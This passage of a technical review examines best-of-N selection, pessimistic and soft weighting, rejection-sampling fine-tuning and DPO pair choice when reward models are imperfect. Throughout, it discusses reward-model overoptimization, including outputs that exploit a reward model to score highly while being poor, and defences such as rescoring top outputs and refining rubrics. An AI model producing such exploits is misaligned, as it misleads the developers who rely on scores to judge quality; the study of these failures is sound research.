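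Win rate is the natural measure when the only evidence of quality is people's choices between pairs of answers, as with most chat. It is a poor measure when searching for a rare breakthrough, because it doesn't capture the size of the improvement. The guarantee also weakens if the opponent is a different, stronger model. The error term is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of writing an output to the original model's, and L could be enormous for long answers.

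The two camps agree about answers that are either right or wrong. In that case, expected quality and win rate amount to the same thing, and tuned best-of-N is close to optimal under Huang and colleagues' own theory. The camps also agree about an untuned N, since the error term for best-of-N grows with the budget in both analyses.

### Pessimism against best-of-8,192

Huang and colleagues tested four language models on GSM8K, on MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and drew batches of 8,192 from them. Four reward models scored the answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, compared with choosing an answer at random, for the smallest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), and the largest, ArmoRM (about 8 billion).

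| Language model and task | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-N did worse than a random answer in 9 of 11 combinations of language model and task. Pessimism beat best-of-N in 10 of the 11 and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, pessimism lost to best-of-N in 7 of 11. Across all four reward models, pessimism won 28 comparisons, lost 15 and tied one, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

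The OASST results also suggest that small audits can miss failures. Gui and colleagues found no failures in mathematics, but they used 32 outputs per prompt and different reward models.

This comparison favours pessimism, because the team reported it at its best η while best-of-N used all 8,192 samples. When the team also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues expected this, since all these tasks have right and wrong answers. Tasks where answers vary by degree in quality would test their theory more clearly, but they ran only a preliminary test of this kind, with 128 chat prompts.

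The losses with ArmoRM look avoidable, since pessimism turns into best-of-N as η approaches zero. A smaller η would presumably have closed the gap on GSM8K with Mistral-7B. But the developer would need checked answers to choose η, just as they would to choose N.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for this choice called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs, each with a score and a measure of true quality, and returns the best setting for a given selection rule.

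1. Convert the scores to quantiles.
2. Write the expected true quality of the selected output as a function of the setting, which may be N, β or the μ described below.
3. Find the value at which its slope is zero, with a standard root-finding method.

For soft best-of-N, the slope is the covariance between true quality and score quantile among the outputs that the rule currently selects. Raising β shifts probability towards higher scores, which improves average true quality as long as the better outputs in that group tend to score higher. Once the covariance reaches zero, raising β further lowers average true quality.

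The method relies on a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any pattern of true quality, which is too strong. Suppose quality equals the quantile up to 0.9, is zero from there to 0.999, and is 1 above that. Expected quality under best-of-N is then 0.41 at N = 1, 0.50 at N = 3, 0.07 at N = 30 and 0.99 at N = 5,000. A root-finder could stop at the bottom of the dip. Computing expected quality over the whole range of settings avoids this problem. The theorem does hold if the calibration curve turns only once.

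They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the budget random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. An output at quantile u has a weight of

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)),

which reaches μ + 1 at the top. This equals the average number of samples, so the rule is no more cautious than ordinary best-of-N at the same cost. Its advantage is that μ can take any positive value, and that its output closely matches the distribution with the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. At equal expected score, its divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for that same distribution, so a developer can use Best-of-Poisson to try out different penalties without retraining the model.

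In the test with 60,000 summaries, Khalaf and colleagues made the top 5% of scores misleading. Soft best-of-N with the best β then gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N at budgets of about 50 or more. They also trained small reward models on partly mislabelled comparisons, as Coste and colleagues had done, and used them to select from up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, soft selection with a well-chosen β kept quality at about the peak that best-of-N reached with the right N. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best β was zero, which means choosing at random.

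### A separate weighting for each prompt

A single setting may limit the top scores too much for some prompts and too little for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses the weighting for each prompt based on how its highest scores are distributed.

1. Sample N outputs and divide their scores by the maximum possible score, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N. For each one, compute ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)), where r is the score and r′ is the next score below the top K. The average of these is the tail index κ.
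3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median index over many prompts.
4. Give each output the weight (1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α−1)), where λ is a fixed temperature, and return one output with probability proportional to weight.

When α is close to 1, the weights are those of soft best-of-N with β = 1/λ. At α = 2, the weights rise linearly with the reward-model score, and Hsu and colleagues treat this linear weighting as pessimism.

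They call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many scores are close to the maximum. In their model, the share of outputs within a distance x of the maximum score is x^(1/κ). With κ = 4, about 32% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum. With κ = 0.25, one in 100 million does. This differs from the heavy-tailed error discussed earlier, which means that very large errors are fairly common. κ doesn't directly measure scoring errors, since a reward model could give a third of outputs nearly full marks because they are all excellent.

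The theory behind the rule doesn't close this gap. Hsu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the loss from bold and cautious weights, and these bounds treat the reward model's average error as a fixed number that doesn't depend on κ. κ also comes from the scores alone, so like every label-free warning sign, it can't distinguish between cases with the same scores but opposite labels.

The tests used three language models, the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues, and values of N from 1 to 1,024. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of best-of-N and soft best-of-N often rose and then fell as N grew. With pessimism, both the score and the accuracy levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the decline. The pattern was the same for chat prompts from AlpacaFarm, where a stronger reward model was used to measure true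 quality. The paper presents these results mainly as curves.

The early levelling-off may be partly due to how Hsu and colleagues write the pessimistic rule. Their straight line has no cutoff, so even poor outputs keep some weight. In the table of five outputs, the version by Huang and colleagues never returns the output that scored 0.2, while the version without a cutoff returns it 10% of the time at λ = 0.2 and returns the top output only 30% of the time. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no choice of λ makes the version without a cutoff select more strongly than best-of-2. If the experiments used this version, it would level off early with any reward model, and the result would be little evidence about pessimism with a cutoff. Best-of-Tails has a similar limit. With evenly spread scores, it selects no more strongly than best-of-N with N = 2 + κ₀/κ, which is 3 for a typical prompt.

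The estimate of κ is also fragile. Its standard error is about κ/√K, or 18% of its value at N = 1,024 and 38% at N = 50, and Hsu and colleagues warn against relying on it below 50 samples. The estimate also depends on where the developer sets the maximum possible score. If the top score is 0.9 and the next is 0.8, then K = 1 gives κ = 0.69. Doubling the maximum rescales these scores to 0.45 and 0.40, and κ drops to 0.09, although the outputs and their order are the same. If κ₀ stayed at 0.1, α would fall from 1.87 to 1.47. Recomputing κ₀ on the new scale would offset some of this, but prompts whose scores come closest to the old maximum would change the most.

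## Does the answer change when the chosen outputs become training data?

The answer does change. Developers who train on high-scoring outputs may compare scores across prompts, so shrinkage can change which outputs they keep even if it preserves the order within each prompt. Discarding the top outputs matters less than it does when selecting a single answer, because each output is only a small part of the training set. But scoring mistakes do more harm, because the model learns to repeat them.

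### How selected outputs change the model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own highest-scoring outputs, using the same method as ordinary training on example answers. Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Developers often reuse the prompts from earlier instruction training and typically sample at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 so the outputs vary.

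A bad best-of-N winner spoils only one answer unless it is used for training. After fine-tuning on it, the model may produce similar outputs without any selection, and the next round then selects from the new model's outputs. Suppose the developer trains on the best of N outputs for each prompt and the new model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly. A winner scores below quantile u of the original model's scores with probability u^N, so the best of N outputs from the new model scores below it with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). Two rounds of best-of-8 therefore select as strongly as one round of best-of-64, and three rounds as strongly as one round of best-of-512.

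If the model learned to reproduce the chosen outputs exactly after each round of best-of-8, average quality in the earlier example where 1% of outputs exploit the reward model would rise from 0.55 to 0.70 after one round. It would then fall to 0.51 after two rounds and 0.20 after three, when 99% of outputs would be exploits. A developer who checked only the first round would see an improvement. Real fine-tuning copies the chosen outputs less exactly, so the decline would probably be slower.

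Repeated rounds of sampling and training can help when the scores are reliable. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used a program to check a model's answers to counting problems and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Accuracy was 70.1% after three rounds, compared with 66.9% after a single round on the same prompts.

The model also learns features of the kept outputs that nobody meant to select. In *CacheRL* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, GPT-5 graded 1,527 answers and the developers kept the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5. The kept answers averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, partly because an earlier filter had removed long examples. Training on the kept answers alone cut the rate of tool calling from 83% to 52%. Mixing them with the original data fixed this.

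### One threshold for every prompt

Suppose a developer has two outputs for each of two prompts and wants to keep three of the four. For each prompt, score and quality both average 0 over all possible outputs, but the score is much more reliable for prompt A than for prompt B.

| Output | Score | Shrinkage factor | Expected quality | Kept by score | Kept by expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
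| A1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| A2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| B1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| B2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes | no |

Shrinkage leaves A1 ahead of A2 and B1 ahead of B2, so best-of-N would pick the same winners with or without it. But shrinkage replaces B2 with A2 in the training set, which raises the average expected quality from 0.73 to 0.87.

Prompts also differ in how good their outputs are on average, and shrinking a score's lead over its prompt's average does not account for this. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so a high average score does not necessarily mean that the outputs are good.

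In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether these averages are useful. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of all responses that a reward model scored highest. Six reward models selected sets with average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from 12 separately generated responses, from the scores of its responses. This preserved the order within every prompt but replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses and lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33. Two recent AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse sets after the subtraction.

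The prompt averages therefore contained useful information about quality. Most of the possible improvement would have come from choosing better how many responses to keep from each prompt. The best possible allocation would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 without changing how any reward model ranked responses within a prompt. Ranking those responses perfectly as well would have added only about 0.05.

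An empirical Bayes variant, which shrank the estimated prompt averages before subtracting them, also lowered the ratings. Unlike the shrinkage in the example, it still removed part of each prompt's average. A test closer to the example fitted one slope for the prompt's average score and another for a response's difference from that average. It changed the ratings by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear improvement. But it used the same two slopes for every prompt, so it could not correct for a reward model that is reliable on some prompts but not others.

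Prompt averages may be less useful on other data. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores lay between prompts. A single threshold on HelpSteer2 would therefore favor some prompts with little support from the human ratings. Thresholds also transferred poorly from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2. A threshold set to keep 30% of responses on half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

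Training can improve the prompt averages directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating, and these models selected responses about 0.1 points better than otherwise identical models trained without that target. The models without it were slightly more accurate within prompts, so choosing a model by ordinary ranking accuracy would have meant choosing one that selected worse responses. It is less certain that better selection produces a better language model. A preliminary comparison of fine-tuning on data selected with and without the subtraction found no difference.

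Applying the same threshold to every prompt can leave hard problems underrepresented in the training data, even when the scores are perfect. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from hard problems, because the model rarely solved them. Hard problems made up a third of the prompts.

### Do developers leave out the top?

Recent papers that describe their selection rules generally discard low-scoring outputs, and none of the three described here removes an output for scoring too high. *Helios* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy industry, describes ranking the candidates with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top k. *RubricHub* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring response if it passes a minimum score. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) keeps the best of several chains of reasoning only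 if it improves the prediction of the correct item.

*Ada-RS* (2026) offers a softer rule that accepts each output with a probability based on its standardized score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the prompt's average. This keeps more variety but ignores how much the scores differ in absolute terms. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 get the same standardized values as 0, 5 and 10. If the small differences are mostly noise, standardizing enlarges them, whereas empirical Bayes would shrink them heavily.

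Discarding the highest-scoring outputs would, in many cases, lower the quality of the training data only slightly. Suppose a developer keeps the top 10% of outputs for every prompt, and quality rises linearly from 0.3 to 0.8 across the ranks. Discarding the top 1% and keeping the next 9% lowers the average quality of the training data by only 0.0025. If the top 1% exploits the reward model, as in the earlier example, discarding it raises the average from 0.72 to 0.78. Discarding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such exploitation is above about 4%.

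Discarding the highest scores also lowers quality less in training data than in best-of-N selection when the best outputs lie far out in the tail. If quality and reward-model error are both normally distributed with equal variance, leaving out the top 1% lowers the training data's average quality from 1.24 to 1.17, while dropping the winner of best-of-16 lowers expected quality by 0.34.

### Why errors at the top matter most

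Reinforcement learning uses scores differently, but it also depends mainly on the highest ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study a model trained to raise its score with a penalty on KL divergence. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the score has the same distribution but may order the outputs wrongly. The ideal trained model multiplies the probability of an output with score u by a factor proportional to e^(βu), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Its average quality is therefore

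β/(e^β − 1) · ∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(βu) du.

This is the formula for V(N) with exponential weights, which are also the weights of soft best-of-N when N is large. The KL divergence depends only on β, so scoring errors affect which outputs the model moves towards but not how far it moves from its original outputs. At β = 10, the top 10% of scores get 63% of the weight and the bottom half get less than 1%.

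Zhang and colleagues compared scores that reverse the order of the best outputs with scores that reverse the order of the worst. Putting such cases into the formula gives these average qualities:

| Error in the score | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 30 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Top half reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
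| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A score that ranks only the top 10% correctly is useless at β = 5 and almost perfect at β = 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough to guide training.

But how far quality falls depends on the kind of error. Reversing the order of the top 10% does little damage, because the highest-scoring output is still better than 90% of the others. An exploit does more damage because it gives a bad output the highest score. The simulated scores also depend only on quality, so they can't represent a reward model that gives two equally good answers different scores because one is longer.

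### Scoring the top again

If the most harmful errors affect only a few outputs, a developer can rescore those outputs with a better method instead of shrinking or discarding their scores. In the example with 1% exploits, best-of-64 has an average quality of 0.51. In 99.6% of batches, at least one of the top four outputs isn't an exploit. If a second check can recognize exploits, applying it to those four and returning the highest-scoring one that passes raises average quality to 0.79. That matches the exact 1% cut, and the developer doesn't need to know where the fault begins. Excellent outputs are also kept unless the second check rejects them.

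*Chasing the Tail* develops a better way to score answers by studying the best ones closely. It uses rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt.

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for the prompt and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share that it meets.
2. Strong language models write candidate answers, because the model in training would rarely write such good ones.
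3. The current rubric scores the candidates, and the two with the highest scores go back to GPT-4.1.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the two and adds or refines criteria to capture them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied under the first rubric. The refined rubric added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

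Zhang and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning. They compared refinement on pairs from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) with refinement on pairs from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and on great answers from a wider set of models. The table gives the percentage of wins against Qwen3-8B and the scores on two professional benchmarks:

| Rubric used in training | General, wins | Health, wins | HealthBench | Finance, wins | PRBench-Finance |
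|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so some of the gain in wins may reflect its preferences. Performance also improved on the two benchmarks, which use criteria written by experts.

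The refined rubrics were still poor at ordering the best answers. On pairs of strong responses, their agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as wrong, while on pairs of weaker responses it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Overoptimization began later in training but still occurred. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that true quality also peaked and then declined when training on medical rubrics. Leaving out about half of the criteria during training reduced the decline but barely changed the peak.

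A better reward model can also improve rejection sampling. *C2* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the best of eight responses per prompt. Choosing those responses with a reward model that writes rubrics, rather than one that only reasons about the answers, raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 39.9% to 42.1%. The rubric-writing model took about 2.3 times as long to run, which is a reason to use it only on the top few outputs.

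*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also re-examines the highest-scoring responses, but to find faults. Its method prompts a language model to find serious flaws that appear in the higher-scoring responses and not in the lower-scoring ones, then turns those flaws into penalties.

### Which outputs make good pairs?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the outputs it keeps. In Chaudhry's tests, reinforcement learning that also used the failed outputs beat it by 8 to 11 points. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler way to use low-scoring outputs. It trains on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. Developers often sample about five outputs per prompt, then use the highest-scoring one as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output.

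Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that performance under this rule fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. To find out why, they picked seven of 200 outputs per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained each of four language models on all 21 possible pairings.

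Xiao and colleagues found that training worked best when the rejected output's reward was two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that output with the one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The usual rule of pairing the highest and lowest outputs gave about 3 points less. Those pairs also had the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting.

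This finding concerns the lower tail and does not show that developers should discard the highest scores. With a suitable rejected output, results improved as the score of the chosen output rose. About five of 200 normally distributed scores lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so skipping them did no obvious harm, but choosing the highest also worked well. The final recipe chooses the highest-scoring of all the outputs and rejects the lowest-scoring of a random five. Xiao and colleagues use the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but with normal scores the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. With this rule, performance mostly kept improving as the number of samples increased to 200.

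Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the rejected response matters much less than the chosen one. They sorted five responses per prompt by score and trained on different pairings. When they always chose the best response, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response they rejected. When they always rejected the worst, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. In a separate test, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between the two responses stayed about the same, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

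The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the worst of five responses is much less extreme than the lowest of 200 and is close to what Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting. Pan and colleagues also defined quality by a reward model's score. They found that choosing the highest-scoring of five responses works well, but they didn't test the far upper tail, where that score is most likely to mislead.

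Their theory suggests why errors there could be costly. If chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws, the model that minimizes the DPO loss multiplies the original probability of each output by

(p_chosen / p_rejected)^(1/β),

apart from a constant, where the two p's are the output's probabilities of being drawn as chosen and as rejected. Here β is the strength of DPO's pull towards the original model, typically 0.03 to 0.1. Suppose the chosen outputs are best-of-N winners and the rejected ones are random. The ratio is then N·u^(N−1), and raising it to the power 1/β gives the same distribution as best-of-N with a budget of 1 + (N − 1)/β. With N = 5 and β = 0.1, that is best-of-41.

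In the example with 1% exploits, a model that exactly imitated the best of five would average 0.69 in quality. The DPO minimizer would average 0.59, barely above the 0.55 of a random output, because exploits would make up 34% of its outputs, compared with 5% for the imitating model. Training usually stops well short of the minimizer, but a number of samples that is safe for best-of-N may still be too large for building DPO pairs.
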